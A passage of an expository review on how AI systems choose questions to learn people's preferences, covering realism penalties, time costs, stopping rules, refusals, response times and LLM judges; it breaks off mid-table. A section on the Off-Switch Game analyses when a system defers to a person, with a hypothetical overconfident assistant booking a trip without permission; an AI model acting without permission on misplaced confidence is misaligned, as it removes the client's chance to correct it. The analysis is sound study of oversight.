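Suppose a strange question has a usefulness of 0.87 and a log-likelihood of −10, and a realistic one has 0.47 and −2, which makes the realistic one about 3,000 times as likely. At λ = 0.01 their scores are 0.77 and 0.45, so the strange question scores higher. At λ = 0.1 they are −0.13 and 0.27, so the realistic one does. The scores are equal at λ = 0.05.

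Reddy and colleagues found no value of λ that worked everywhere. In a simple navigation task, the system started in one corner during training and in the opposite corner afterwards, next to a trap it had never seen. With no penalty, it learned to recognise every unsafe position and never entered the trap, while systems that asked only about behaviour in the training environment failed 75% of the time. The researchers had designed this task to require unrealistic questions. For handwritten digits, an intermediate penalty worked best. In a car-racing game, it was best to allow only sequences that the learned model of the game could produce. Some sequences there remained incomprehensible even at high values of λ, so the researchers also had to start each one from a real scene and restrict it further.

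ReQueST also helped only when the system had to act in unfamiliar situations. When the researchers tested the digit and navigation systems in the same conditions as in training, ReQueST did no better than asking about real behaviour, and sometimes did worse.

All the users in these experiments were simulated and answered from the true rewards or labels, so an incomprehensible question couldn't confuse them. In the digit task, the questions that maximised disagreement were images that looked coherent but ambiguous. They are an improvement on Lang and Baum's blurs because they look like digits, but a real person might still hesitate between two readings. In the navigation task, too, such questions clustered around the edges of the goal and the trap. The penalty makes questions less strange, but it doesn't make the choice between answers any less close.

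*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with real people. The system had to collect apples in a three-dimensional arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena so that the system could learn to predict what it would see. In two further rounds of feedback, which took 10 hours, a contractor watched short imagined clips and drew a curve showing how good each moment was. The first 500 clips came from random actions. The system optimised the other 200 for high or low predicted reward, and left out the clips on which it was most uncertain.

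The finished system ate two of the three apples on average. A standard learner that received the true rewards ate all three, but fell at least 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST had between 3 and 20 times fewer falls, including the contractors' own falls during exploration. This shows that people can give useful answers about invented cases if the cases look real enough. How much the choice of clips contributed is unclear, because the researchers did not compare the optimised clips with 200 additional random ones.

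### What the system never finds out

Every one of these limits leaves the system ignorant about the cases it may not ask about. Suppose that in all the movements a household robot has recorded, going faster also meant passing closer to obstacles, by the same amount. One person likes speed, with a weight of +1, but dislikes closeness to obstacles, with a weight of −2. Another dislikes speed, with a weight of −1, and doesn't care about obstacles. If one movement is d units faster than another, it is also d units closer, and its value changes by

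first person: d − 2d = −d

second person: −d

In an empty room, the first person wants the robot to hurry and the second wants it to slow down. But the two give the same answers to every question about real movements, so even a million such questions would not help identify which person the robot serves.

To tell them apart, the robot must invent a pair of movements that differ in speed but come equally close to obstacles. A cap on the distance from known cases would permit a small difference in speed. At a difference of 2 units, the answer carries 0.47 bits of information. With a cap of 0.5, it carries 0.04 bits, and the person picks the better movement only 62% of the time. For small differences, halving the cap roughly quadruples the number of questions needed. So a cap slows the robot down, whereas a ban on invented questions would stop it completely, but a tight cap leads back to near-ties.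 A designer could set the cap at the edge of the range where people's error rates have been measured. Under the logistic model, this may lose little information, since stopping at a difference of 8 in the earlier table loses at most 0.13 bits per question.

A realism penalty leaves different gaps, because it depends on the system's training data. ReQueST could ask about the digits 0 to 4, although its training task contained only 5 to 9, because the researchers had trained its image generator on all ten. A generator trained only on 5 to 9 would have rated a 0 as unrealistic. When a designer removes outliers, the gap is whatever those examples had in common. For example, if the removed outliers are questions about text in photographs, the system will not learn to read that text, but users will still ask about it.

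Sometimes the system can do without the missing cases. Rahtz and colleagues repeated their experiment after removing every recording in which a contractor fell off the edge or touched a forbidden object, and the system behaved about as safely as before. People could still mark positions close to the edge as bad. But the researchers warn that some dangers have no earlier stage that people could mark as bad. For example, a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe the moment it opens its grip.

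Gaps in what a system has learned are more dangerous when the system doesn't detect them. In Reddy and colleagues' navigation task, the first recordings showed neutral positions in the lower left and good ones at the goal, further up and to the right. The reward model wrongly rated positions further in the same direction, beyond the goal, as good too. The system found the mistake because it was allowed to ask about those positions. If invented questions had been banned, the system would have acted on the mistake.

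Karamcheti and colleagues suggest that systems should learn to abstain on inputs they can't handle. A designer can apply the same idea here by letting the system act only within the range it may ask about. The robot would then stop at the door of the empty room and ask whether to go fast or slow. By then the person is standing in front of a real empty room, so the question is no longer exotic.

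## Weighing information against difficulty, and deciding when to stop

Even among the questions a designer allows, some take much longer to answer than others. A client may choose between two flights in seconds but need a minute to compare two holidays that differ in price, length and climate. If the computer assistant ranks questions by information gain alone, it will ask about the holidays even when that question is only slightly more informative.

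### A price for every second

The simplest remedy is to subtract from each question's information gain a penalty proportional to the time it takes. Suppose the designer sets the penalty at 0.004 bits per second, which makes one bit worth 250 seconds of the client's time.

| Question | Information gain (bits) | Answering time (seconds) | Charge (bits) | Net value (bits) | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
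| Hard | 0.20 | 60 | 0.24 | −0.04 | 0.0033 |
| Easy | 0.12 | 15 | 0.06 | +0.06 | 0.0080 |
| Trivial | 0.01 | 1 | 0.004 | +0.006 | 0.0100 |

The hard question offers the most information but isn't worth asking when time is weighted this heavily, so the assistant asks the easy one. It would ask the hard one if each second counted against a question by less than about 0.0018 bits.

The time penalty should cover all the time the person loses, including the wait for the question. In Bıyık and colleagues' robot experiment, participants waited about 45 seconds for each question. At this penalty rate, the wait alone would subtract 0.18 bits, leaving the easy question with a net value of −0.12.

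It is hard to decide how much difficulty to accept for each bit of information because a bit has no fixed value. Saar-Tsechansky and Provost, in *Active-Learning for Decision-Making*, discuss a mobile phone company that must decide which customers to offer an incentive to renew their contracts. The data that best improve its estimates of who will leave may not best improve its choice of who gets the offer.

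Measuring the value of information in money avoids this problem. In the earlier example with 1,000 offers of help, halving a $5 error in the estimated value of the client's time saved about $235. For a client who values an hour at $20, that saving would justify nearly twelve hours of questions. With only ten offers, the saving would be about $2.35, enough to justify seven minutes. The assistant is still trying to learn the $20 figure, but a rough estimate is enough to tell whether the questions are worth minutes or hours of the client's time.

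### Predicting the time, and dividing by it

The assistant also has to predict how long an answer will take before it asks. Settles's survey describes a 2008 study in which he, Craven and Friedland examined how long people took to annotate four real datasets. In some of them, the times varied considerably between items and also depended on the annotator. A model trained on a few timed examples could sometimes predict the rest well, and did better than a simple rule based on text length.

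With such predictions, a designer can divide information gain by time instead of subtracting a penalty, which makes sense when the total time is fixed. Four easy questions take as long as one hard question and provide up to 0.48 bits instead of 0.20 if their answers don't overlap.

Dividing information gain by time means the designer doesn't have to decide how many bits a second is worth, but it favours trivial questions, as the last column of the table shows. Much of that advantage disappears if the designer counts the time it takes to turn to a new question. With an extra five seconds for each, the trivial question falls to 0.0017 bits per second and the easy one only to 0.006. The ratio also gives the assistant no stopping point, because information gain is never negative. The designer has to add a minimum rate, which again means deciding how many bits a second is worth. Here the minimum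 is 0.004 bits per second, because a question has a positive net value exactly when it provides more than that.

The evidence for division is mixed. Settles reports that it didn't reliably beat random choice on several language tasks, even with the true times, although other researchers found that it worked for labelling parts of speech. Those experiments didn't measure informativeness as information about a person's values, so they mainly show that asking fewer questions doesn't always mean less work.

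People may also refuse to answer. In *Proactive learning*, Donmez and Carbonell (2008) drop four assumptions of ordinary active learning: that the answerer is never wrong, always answers, is the only one available and charges the same for every question. They look for the most useful choices within a budget. For the assistant, a client's reluctance lowers a question's expected gain but not necessarily the time it takes. If the client spends 15 seconds on the easy question and then skips it half the time, the question provides 0.06 bits on average, which only just covers the charge for those 15 seconds.

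### Counting difficulty once

A penalty for the time a question takes is separate from the risk of a wrong answer, which information gain already takes into account. A designer who also penalizes a question because people are likely to get it wrong counts that difficulty twice.

The double count is easiest to see in a rule that gives extra weight to the person's uncertainty:

score = H(answer) − w · average H(answer | values)

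At w = 1 this score is information gain. Suppose a question splits the robot's hypotheses evenly and people answer it correctly 88% of the time. The robot's uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit and the person's is 0.527, so the question provides 1 − 0.527 = 0.47 bits. At w = 2 it scores 1 − 2 × 0.527 = −0.05. A useless question, to which everybody gives the same answer 99.9% of the time, scores −0.01, so the robot would choose it over the informative one.

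The extra weight also gives little protection against a model that underestimates human error, because it multiplies the uncertainty that the model predicts. For the unfamiliar holidays in the earlier test, the logistic model predicted 98% correct answers, which implies only 0.13 bits of human uncertainty. Doubling the weight on that uncertainty lowers the score from 0.87 to 0.74 bits, but the answers were actually worth about 0.28 bits. A designer who thinks the model is too optimistic would do better to correct the error curve.

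Another design excludes every question whose predicted reliability falls below a minimum, say 90%, and ranks the rest by information gain. The designer doesn't have to set a weight for difficulty or predict answer times, and can check whether answers meet the minimum by repeating questions. But the questions about unfamiliar holidays would still pass, because this design relies on the same faulty prediction of 98% reliability. Late in learning, the minimum also removes the near-ties that could still teach the robot something and leaves questions whose answers the robot can already predict.

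Penalizing a question for the time it takes, or the boredom or frustration it causes, doesn't count errors twice, even if near-ties also take longest to answer, because the client loses that time whether or not the answer is right.

### When the best question is not worth asking

Bıyık and colleagues use subtraction both to choose questions and to decide when to stop. At each step the robot looks for the question with the highest

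net value = information gain − c(Q)

where c(Q) is the cost of question Q. The cost can represent the time the person needs, how many similar questions they have already seen, or how hard the options are to interpret. In their experiments it depends on how the two options differ:

c(Q) = ε − (largest feature difference) + (second-largest feature difference)

where ε is a constant. With ε = 3, a pair of movements that differ by 2 units in speed and 0.3 in distance from obstacles costs 1.3 bits. If they differ by 1.8 in distance instead, the cost is 2.8. The formula thus favours options that differ mainly in one feature, which may be easier to compare.

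But such questions reveal little about trade-offs. A choice between a fast and a slow movement at the same distance from obstacles shows whether the person likes speed, but not how much extra risk they would accept for it. The formula also biases the robot towards extremes, because the cost keeps falling as the main difference grows. With ε = 3, a pair that differs by 4 in speed alone has a cost of −1 bit, so its net value is positive even if the answer gives no information, and the robot never stops. The 2020 paper requires costs to be positive, so ε has to exceed any such difference in the pool.

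The researchers set ε using simulations, not measurements of people's effort. They ran 100 simulated users, recorded the value of ε that would bring each user's best net value to zero once learning had levelled off, and took the average. They then tested this average on 100 other simulated users. In all four tasks, the robot stopped close to the point where its total information minus total cost was highest. The test shows that the stopping rule works when people behave as the model assumes, but not that the cost formula describes what people find hard.

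The 2019 paper proves that the robot should stop asking questions if and only if the best available net value is negative. The proof relies on diminishing returns.

1. The information from a series of answers is what the first provides, plus what each later answer adds to the ones before it.
2. On average, a later answer adds no more than it would provide if the robot asked that question now, because earlier answers reduce the robot's uncertainty about it and leave the person's own unchanged.
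3. The net value of a series therefore can't exceed the sum of the net values its questions have now, and each of these is at most the current best.
4. If the current best is −0.04 bits, five more questions are expected to lose at least 0.20.

Conversely, if the best question has a net value of zero or more, asking it doesn't lower the expected total, so the robot has no reason to stop.

The second step is safe for a list of questions fixed in advance. A robot that chooses each question after hearing the previous answer can sometimes do better, because one answer may make another question more valuable. Suppose a client always travels either by plane or by train, with equal probability, and in each case is equally likely to prefer an aisle or a window seat. The assistant can ask three questions:

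- "Plane or train?" provides 1 bit and costs 1.05.
- "Which seat on a plane?" costs 0.85. Train travellers always answer "aisle", so only one client in four answers "window", and the question provides 0.81 bits.
- "Which seat on a train?" has the same cost and provides the same information, because plane travellers always answer "aisle".

Every question has a negative net value, so under the theorem the assistant should stop. But if it asks about the means of transport and then about the right kind of seat, it gets 2 bits for 1.90, a net gain of 0.10. Following the rule can therefore make the assistant stop too early when one answer determines what to ask next. Planning several steps ahead avoids this but takes more computation. *A POMDP Formulation of Proactive Learning* treats a related problem as a sequence of decisions, with several answerers who may refuse, make mistakes or charge different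 amounts for different items.

The proof also assumes that answers are independent given the person's values, and that questions won't become easier to answer later. Fatigue, or a habit such as always picking the cheapest plan, can violate the first assumption, and practice can violate the second. If a client needs 60 seconds for the first holiday comparison but 20 for each later one, the net value is −0.04 for the first comparison but could be +0.12 for the next. An assistant following the theorem would stop before the client had any practice.

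### Questions that show what the robot has learned

So far the robot decides when to stop, and the person can't tell whether it is right. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, let people judge this from the questions themselves. In their main example, a robot arm has already learned where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. The most informative question may compare a low movement that stacks the dishes with a high one that doesn't. A person who sees this question will probably conclude that the robot still hasn't learned where to stack them.

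Their robot chooses the question with the highest

information gain + λ · (person's belief in what the robot has really learned)

where λ sets how much the second term counts. To estimate that belief, the robot uses a simple model of the person, who looks at the last few questions. If both options always stack the dishes, the person concludes that the robot knows about stacking. If the heights vary, the person concludes that it is unsure about height.

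In an online test that supported this model, 50 people watched videos of questions chosen only to reveal what the robot had learned, and correctly inferred which preferences it was sure about. In simulations, however, such questions taught the robot no more than random ones, so the robot needs both terms to choose its questions.

Ten people then taught a real robot, once with questions chosen for information gain alone and once with questions chosen by the combined score. They rated the combined-score questions as easier and noticed no significant difference in how well the robot had learned. In a follow-up, ten other people could answer up to twelve questions and stop whenever they thought the robot was ready. The robot was usually ready after two to four questions. Participants answered all twelve when the questions were chosen for information alone, but stopped after about six with the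 combined score. In another task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up, and participants noticed only when the questions were chosen by the combined score.

These studies were small and covered a few simple tasks, but telling people when they could stop cut the number of questions from twelve to six. That saves more of a person's time than most changes to the selection rule could. The combined score has no built-in stopping point. As the robot learns, the information term shrinks towards zero but the other term remains, so the robot keeps showing what it has learned until the person is satisfied.

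This gives the person a chance to catch some errors. If the robot is wrongly sure that plates belong in a heap, both options will show a heap, and the person can see the mistake. They can't catch an error that the options never show, such as a mistaken belief about how to move in an empty room when every question is set in a crowded kitchen.

### Stopping while still uncertain

Some systems are supposed to leave a decision to a person whenever they are unsure what that person wants. *Reliable prediction* describes a form of learning that works this way. For each question, the learner either makes a prediction or declines and receives the answer, so it can reduce its uncertainty by asking. This stops working if the answers are unreliable. A simple learner might keep a list of hypotheses and cross out any that an answer contradicts. If 60% of answers are correct, it will cross out the true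 hypothesis after two or three answers on average.

How well a stopping rule works in this situation depends on the answer model. Suppose the assistant thinks its client is equally likely to want adventure or rest on a long trip. It can ask about any number of unfamiliar trips, and the client answers correctly 60% of the time. Each question takes 10 seconds, which the assistant counts as a loss of 0.04 bits.

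If the assistant knows this error rate, it expects 0.03 bits from an answer. The net value is negative, so it asks nothing and remains at 50%. If it wrongly assumes 80% accuracy, it expects 0.28 bits and starts asking. Under this assumption, another question is worth asking until one side leads by three answers, which takes about eight answers on average. By then the assistant is 98.5% sure, but it is right only 77% of the time. If the wording of the questions misleads the client, so that only 45% of answers are correct, the assistant ends up just as sure but is wrong about 65% of the time.

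With independent errors, the overconfident assistant learns something, since 77% is better than a guess. But at 98.5% confidence, it sees little reason to leave the decision to its client.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, analyses that choice. A robot has a plan but doesn't know how much the plan is worth to a person. The robot can carry out the plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the person decide whether to switch the robot off. If the person never errs, proposing the plan is always at least as good as the alternatives, because the person stops exactly the harmful plans. This advantage shrinks as the person makes more mistakes and as the robot becomes more certain of the plan's worth.

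A simple version shows how the two interact. Suppose the plan is worth +10 or −10, the robot believes it is good with probability p, and the person judges it correctly with probability a. Switching off is worth 0, and the other two choices are worth

carry out the plan: 10 · (2p − 1)

let the person decide: 10 · (p + a − 1)

Letting the person decide is better than having the robot act whenever the person's reliability, a, is greater than the robot's confidence, p.

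Suppose the client judges a complete itinerary correctly 90% of the time, which is more often than they correctly answer questions about unfamiliar trips. The assistant that stopped at 50% calculates an expected value of 0 for booking without permission and 4 for letting the client decide, so it defers. The overconfident assistant calculates 9.7 for booking and 8.8 for deferring, so it books. But it is right only 77% of the time, so booking is actually worth 5.4 and deferring 6.7.

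An assistant that knows people make errors can also become less willing to defer to them. If it is 70% sure of an itinerary and thinks its client judges itineraries correctly only 60% of the time, it expects a payoff of 4 from acting and 3 from deferring. Acting is better if the 60% is accurate. But if the assistant measured that figure on abstract questions about unfamiliar trips, the figure may badly underestimate how well the client judges an actual itinerary.

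A system with a correct model of how people answer will stop asking questions while it is still uncertain. This usually does little harm if only near-ties remain. It can do more harm in unfamiliar cases, where the client may care a great deal about the outcome and still answer badly. A rule that requires each question to yield a minimum number of bits doesn't account for these stakes.

However, a system can stop asking while it is still unsure and choose a cautious action. The assistant could book a refundable ticket, which is worth 8 if the client wants the trip and −1 if not. At 50%, the refundable ticket has an expected value of 3.5, compared with 0 for a non-refundable one. This only works if a cautious option exists, and sometimes the last seat sells out while the assistant waits. The assistant also has to know that it is uncertain. At 98.5% confidence, it expects 7.9 from the refundable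 ticket and 9.7 from the non-refundable one, so it books the non-refundable ticket. But its true success rate is 77%, which makes the expected values 5.9 for the refundable ticket and 5.4 for the non-refundable one.

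## Handling the hard questions that remain

Sometimes a system can neither stop asking nor fall back on a cautious action. For example, before the computer assistant signs a contract for 1,000 hours of help at just under $25 an hour, it has to know whether the client values an hour above or below that price, even if the client finds the question hard. The designer can have the assistant accept a different kind of answer, ask the question several times, or ask somebody else.

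### "About equal" as an answer

A person who has to choose between near-tied options may simply guess, and the learner can't tell a guess from a real preference. Bıyık and colleagues therefore also tested questions with a third answer, "About Equal". Their model has a threshold, δ, for the smallest difference in value that the person notices. If the gap is the value of A minus the value of B, the chances of the three answers are

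P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − gap))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + gap))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

When δ = 0, the third answer never occurs, and the other two follow the logistic model. The table uses δ = 1, the value in their main simulations.

| Value gap | Picks the better option | Says "about equal" | Picks the worse option | Picks the worse option if forced to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
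| 0 | 27% | 46% | 27% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 35% | 45% | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | 73% | 22% | 5% | 12% |
| 4 | 95% | 4% | 1% | 2% |

People say "about equal" eleven times as often at a tie as at a gap of 4, so the answer is evidence that the gap is small. If the learner starts with equal probabilities for a tie and a gap of 4, that answer raises the probability of a tie from 50% to 92%.

The third answer also makes hard questions more informative. If the learner considers gaps of −2, 0 and 2 equally likely, a forced choice provides 0.32 bits, and adding the third answer raises this to 0.39. People who still pick an option are also right more often. At a gap of 2, 94% of them choose the better one, compared with 88% under a forced choice.

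Bıyık and colleagues note that the "about equal" answer prevents volume removal from giving its top score to a pair of identical options, but this depends on the threshold δ. It holds at δ = 1. At δ = ln 2, or about 0.69, a person who sees two identical options is equally likely to give each of the three answers, so volume removal gives the pair its top score even though the answer reveals nothing.

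In simulations of four tasks, offering "about equal" as a third answer reduced the number of wrong answers and made learning faster. To test whether the "about equal" answers themselves helped, the researchers compared a learner that used them with one that discarded them. Using them helped in the driving, tossing and Fetch tasks and made little difference in the abstract one. The learner doesn't have to know the threshold δ in advance. When each simulated user had a different δ between 0 and 2 and the learner had to work it out, offering the third answer still worked better than forcing a choice, though the advantage was smaller than when the learner knew δ.

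All these users followed the model exactly, and the study with real participants used only forced choices. Real people may say "about equal" for other reasons. A client comparing two unfamiliar holidays may give that answer because they don't know which they prefer, even though they would love one and hate the other. The learner would then wrongly infer that the gap is small. Offering "I can't tell" as a separate answer lets the client distinguish not knowing from liking both about equally.

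### When people decline to answer

Yan and colleagues, whose model of errors near a threshold appeared earlier, also show that a person who declines to answer can be much more useful to the learner than one who guesses. Suppose a person at distance d from the threshold, on a scale from 0 to 1, knows the right answer with probability d. If they guess whenever they don't know, their answers at a distance of 0.01 are right 50.5% of the time, and the learner needs around 10,000 answers to detect that advantage over chance. If they say "can't tell" instead, the learner can measure how often they answer. They answer 3% of the time at a distance of 0.03 and 1% of the time at 0.01, and about 400 questions at each distance are enough to detect the difference.

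When people refuse to answer instead of answering wrongly, making the estimate ten times as precise takes only about 10 times as many questions, rather than 100. Yan and colleagues explain that refusals, unlike wrong answers, never mislead the learner.

Their method repeatedly narrows the range that contains the threshold. If the client's hourly rate lies between $0 and $40, the assistant asks several times about $10, $20 and $30, and compares both the answers and the refusals.

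1. If the client answers clearly more often at $10 than at $20, the threshold must be closer to $20, so the assistant drops everything below $10.
2. If the client answers clearly more often at $30 than at $20, it drops everything above $30.
3. If the answers themselves show that the threshold lies above $10 or below $30, it makes the same cuts.

The assistant then repeats the process on the remaining three quarters of the range. It doesn't need to know beforehand how often the client errs or declines. If refusals rise steeply enough near the threshold, it could even ignore the client's answers and use only the refusal rate.

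Refusals help locate the threshold only if people decline more often as the questions get closer to it. Yan and colleagues give an example in which the refusal rate is 68% throughout a range around the threshold. The learner then can't use refusals to find the threshold and has to rely on the noisy answers.

Exotic questions could do more damage. Suppose the client declines to answer more often as prices rise, because they have never hired expensive help. If the comparison of refusals settles each round first, the assistant drops the bottom quarter of the range three times and ends up searching above $23, although the true rate is $20. The method treats a refusal as meaning "these are equally good", but it can also mean "I know nothing about this".

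A designer can also use refusals to avoid hard questions. *CLARIFY* (2025) does this for learners that compare short clips of a simulated robot. It learns a space where clearly different clips lie far apart, and uses it to choose pairs that people can tell apart. In tests on four tasks with a simulated answerer that skips close pairs, 76%, 63%, 69% and 47% of its questions were clear enough to answer, higher shares than the comparison methods achieved. Getting 100 usable answers therefore took about 131 questions on the best task and 213 on the worst. People who gave 20 labels in each of three runs also found more of its pairs clear.

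Fewer skipped questions mean less wasted time. But clarity alone is a poor target, because a robot could reach 100% by asking only whether people prefer walking to falling over. *CLARIFY* also reports the best final behaviour on most tasks, which is more persuasive.

The client might also choose the questions. Cakmak and Thomaz (2011), in *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning*, point out that a good teacher can immediately show a learner the two cases on either side of the threshold, which the learner would need a series of questions to find. For rules that require a combination of features, such as "direct and refundable", they calculate that with six possible features a learner may need 96 random examples or between 10 and 64 questions of its own, but at most 7 examples from an ideal teacher.

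The assistant could ask the client for the highest price they would certainly pay for an hour and the lowest they would certainly refuse. If the client says $15 and $28, those two answers give a range whose width shows how unsure the client is. But this requires people to know their own threshold. Cakmak and Thomaz report that people don't naturally choose the best examples, although guidance helps.

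### Ratings and rankings

A strength rating lets people say how much better one option is. Mistakes on near-ties then do less harm, because somebody who picks the wrong option will probably call it only "slightly better", and the learner can give that answer less weight. HelpSteer2-Preference, a collection of judgements on chatbot replies, records a strength from 1 to 3 with each choice. Designers who train reward models on it can make a strong preference count three times as much as a weak one. People may use the scale differently, though, and one client may say "much better" where another would say "slightly better".

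Asking people to rank options gets more information from the time they have already spent reading them. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues trained a system to classify words as positive or negative. They simulated annotators from real ratings and used response times measured with real participants. They compared labelling one word, picking the most extreme of four words and labelling it, and ranking all four and marking where the positive ones end. The ranking has 120 possible outcomes, so it can carry up to 6.9 bits, while a label carries at most one.

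| Type of question | Seconds per question | Questions to reach 75% accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick one of four and label it | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four and mark the boundary | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking cut the number of questions by 85%, but picking one word took slightly less time overall. When the system chose the type of question by bits per second, it reduced the total time by more than 57%.

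Asking for a ranking doesn't make near-ties easier. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues model a ranking of four options as a series of choices, in which the person picks the best of four, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. Under this model, people get the whole order right 66% of the time if neighbouring options are 2 apart in value, but only 12% of the time if they are 0.4 apart. A random order would be right 4% of the time. The model also treats errors in successive choices as independent. Somebody who misreads one holiday's price will probably misplace it against all three others, so the learner would count one mistake as three pieces of evidence.

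### What a quick answer adds

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference, and a system can record the time without asking them to do anything more. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li et al., 2024) uses a model from psychology in which a person gathers evidence until it favours one option strongly enough. The evidence fluctuates randomly but drifts towards the better option, and it drifts faster when the difference in value between the options is larger. In this model, choices follow the logistic curve, and the average decision time falls as the difference grows.

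| Value gap | Picks the better option | Average decision time (exact tie = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0.99 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

People almost always pick the better option whether the gap in value is 4 or 8, so their choices hardly distinguish the two gaps, but the decision time differs by a factor of two. Near a tie, choices are more informative than times, since a gap of 0.4 changes the decision time by only 1%. Response times therefore add little to the answers to hard questions, but on easy questions they can provide enough information to make some hard ones unnecessary.

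To combine the two signals, the learner counts each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1, then divides the average choice by the average decision time. In the model, this ratio is proportional to the value gap. Suppose the client always accepts an hour of help at $5, after an average of 0.8 seconds, and always refuses it at $60, after an average of 0.3 seconds. The ratios are 1.25 and −3.33. If value falls linearly with price, the line through these two points crosses zero at $20, so the assistant has found the client's rate without asking about any price near it.

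The estimate is fragile. If a distraction raises the second average from 0.3 to 0.4 seconds, the line crosses zero at $23. Li and colleagues warn that response times may be unreliable in crowdsourced work, where people's attention varies. Habit can also distort the estimate. Someone who always picks the cheapest plan may answer a difficult trade-off at once, and the learner would treat the speed as a sign of strong preference.

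Li and colleagues tested the method on three datasets of people's real choices and response times. They fitted the model to each participant and then simulated further answers, giving the learner a fixed amount of time to find the best option. Using response times led to fewer mistakes in all three datasets. The learner did about as well without knowing how much of each response time the person had spent reading the question.

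The experiment also included a learner that used only choices and looked for near-ties. It did worse than one that also used only choices but ignored how close the options were. Li and colleagues say this is because near-ties take longer to answer, so fewer fit into the available time, and because it isn't known in advance which pairs are near-ties. In a separate simulation, where every question took the same time and the learner was given the true values, looking for near-ties helped as long as preferences weren't too strong. The experiment is evidence against seeking near-ties when time is short, though the simulated answers came from the model.

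### Asking the same question again

If each answer has the same independent chance of being right, a designer can repeat a question and accept the majority answer. The table shows how many answers are needed to bring the chance of a wrong majority below 5%.

| Chance that one answer is right | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3 |
| 80% | 7 |
| 60% | about 65 |
| 55% | about 270 |
| 52% | about 1,700 |

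If three independent answers each have a 90% chance of being right, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time (0.1% for all three wrong plus 2.7% for exactly two wrong). When the chance p that one answer is right is close to 50%, it takes roughly 0.68 / (p − ½)² independent answers for the majority to be right 95% of the time.

A learner can get by with fewer answers if it stops as soon as one side is far enough ahead. At 60% accuracy, stopping at a lead of eight gives an error of about 4% and takes 37 answers on average instead of 65. If each answer takes 15 seconds, 65 answers take 16 minutes, which may be reasonable before signing a contract that could cost the client $5,000. At 52% accuracy, the 1,700 answers needed would take seven hours.

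Asking a different question is usually better than repeating a near-tie. Suppose the client answers a near-tie correctly 60% of the time. The first answer gives 0.029 bits and the second gives 0.028, so the repeat is almost as informative as the original, but both give little information. A question about something else that the client answers correctly 88% of the time gives 0.47 bits, about 17 times as much as the repeat. Even repeating that easier question gives 0.21 bits. Repeating a near-tie makes sense when a high-stakes decision depends on that comparison and no other question would help to settle it.

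All these figures assume independent errors. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a question's wording misleads everyone who reads it, and that people otherwise answer correctly 90% of the time. A single answer is then right 81% of the time. Treating errors as independent gives a 2.8% chance that the majority of seven answers is wrong, but the true figure is 10.2%. The error never falls below 10%, no matter how many answers the learner collects.

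Statisticians express the same problem through the correlation between answers. If any two answers have a correlation ρ, then n of them fix the average about as precisely as

n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.1, a thousand answers are worth about ten. Even a correlation of 0.02 limits the total to 50, which is fewer than the 65 needed at 60% accuracy.

The way to fix a shared error is to vary whatever might be causing it. The two similar flights from the earlier test differ in value by 0.4, and whichever is listed first gets a bonus of 1. The client picks the better flight only 35% of the time when it is listed second, but 80% of the time when it is listed first. Asking half of the questions in each order gives an average of 58%, so with enough questions the majority of answers will be right.

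Designers can vary the wording or length of the descriptions in the same way, or use a different pair that tests the same trade-off. This is another reason to prefer a new question to an exact repeat. Changing the question won't help if the client relies on a mistaken belief, but asking someone else might. For instance, the client may think the cheaper airline always charges extra for luggage, while another person may know that it doesn't.

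### Choosing who answers

When several people can answer, the learner can choose the question and the person together. Liu and colleagues describe methods for this, known as teacher selection. They give each annotator j a reliability β and multiply the value gap by it:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β_j × (value of A − value of B)))

The learner then scores every combination of question and annotator, for example by information gain, and picks the one with the highest score. Suppose an expert has β = 2 and a novice has β = 0.5. At a value gap of 2, the expert picks the better option 98% of the time and the novice 73%. If the learner can't predict which option is better, the expert's answer provides 0.87 bits and the novice's 0.16. At a gap of 0.4, they provide 0.11 and 0.007 bits. The expert's answer is therefore about five times as informative as the novice's on the clear question and fifteen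 times as informative on the near-tie. If the expert charges ten times as much, the learner should send clear questions to novices and near-ties to the expert.

A single reliability score per person hides how that person's reliability varies by subject. A doctor and a lawyer may have the same average reliability, but the learner should ask the doctor the medical questions and the lawyer the legal ones. Liu and colleagues therefore describe a model in which reliability depends on the type of question. Their method, dual active learning, uses a D-optimal design to choose conversations and annotators together.

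The learner also has to find out who is reliable, and agreement with other annotators is a risky measure of this. If most annotators tend to pick longer replies, the estimated values will favour length, and the annotator with the strongest habit of doing so may get the highest β. Someone with unusual tastes will look unreliable even if they always know what they want.

That matters most when the system serves one person. A travel agent can't say whether a client would rather save $80 or avoid a change of trains, but can say how often people miss that connection, which may make the choice easy. Similarly, someone who has spent a year at sea could describe it before the client answers a question about it. Many exotic questions are hard partly because the person lacks facts, and other people can supply those without replacing the person's own judgement.

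### Sending questions to a language model

Designers who want a cheaper expert increasingly use a language model as a judge. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines a fast reward model with DeepSeek-R1, a slower model that reasons in writing before giving a verdict. The reward model compares two replies and estimates how far the pair is from its training data. If that distance exceeds a threshold, the system sends the pair to DeepSeek-R1.

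The researchers deliberately don't use how close the two replies are to decide which pairs to send. They argue that a judge may not help much when the uncertainty comes from randomness in human preferences. The method is meant for the machine's equivalent of exotic questions rather than for near-ties.

They tested it on two collections of paired replies with known answers, RewardBench and RM-Bench, and compared it with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

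| Collection | Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | none | 87.3% | 87.3% |
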